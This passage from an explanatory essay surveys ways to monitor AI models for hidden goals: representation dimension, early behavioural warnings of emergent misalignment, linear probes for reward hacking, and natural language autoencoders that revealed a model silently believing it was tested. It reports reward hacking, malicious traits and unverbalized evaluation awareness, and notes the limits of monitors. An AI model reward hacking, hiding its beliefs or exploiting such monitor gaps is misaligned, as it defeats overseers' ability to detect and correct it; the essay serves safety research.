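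Hennick and Corlouer's alarm has at least had a test on emergent misalignment, but it tracks losses, not the dimension of representations.

Changes in behaviour can also provide early signals. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested every saved copy during fine-tuning on flawed medical and mathematical data. In the medical runs, the model began to make up facts 18 to 22 copies before it showed malicious traits. In the mathematical runs, it also made up more facts but never showed malicious traits. An alarm based on invented facts would therefore have given an early warning in the medical runs but a false alarm in the mathematical ones. Any geometric trigger should be compared across domains in the same way.

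A second possible use is to find networks that rely on too few features. Image classifiers with strongly compressed representations often transferred worse to new classes, and the corner-seeking mouse had a simpler solution than the cheese-seeking one. If several networks do equally well on a task and one has a much lower dimension, it may make sense to test that one further for shortcuts. The low dimension would only be a reason for suspicion, because some intended goals are simple too, such as running to the right in a game that rewards reaching the end of the level.

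The mouse environment would allow a direct test of both uses. Researchers could train agents with different shares of levels where the cheese is away from the corner, then measure the participation ratio on a fixed set of such levels throughout training. To pass the test, the ratio would have to predict which agents seek the corner among those with equal training reward. It would also have to predict this better than λ and better than a few direct trials with the cheese moved.

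### Reading what the activations contain

Developers have another way to use activations, which is to read their content. The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe, which computes

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

from the activations z and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights w define a direction, so a rotation of the representations changes the answer. In the coin-and-wall example, a probe along u would respond to the coin and ignore the wall, whereas the participation ratio treats the two alike.

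Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes similar probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the intended task. The company found a clear internal signal of this behaviour and built probes to detect it in real time. A probe for a known type of misconduct is more specific than any count of dimensions, but someone has to know what to look for. Li and colleagues' findings also suggest that a direction learned from one kind of misconduct may not work for another.

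Natural language autoencoders depend less on a list of suspected problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a text description and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A change in dimension could not have revealed what the model believed. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and not truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

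Demand for such tools is growing because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason for Anthropic to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs some monitors that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors that Anthropic and Goodfire describe examine the content of representations, and it is unclear whether any laboratory also tracks the dimension of representations to watch for unwanted goals.
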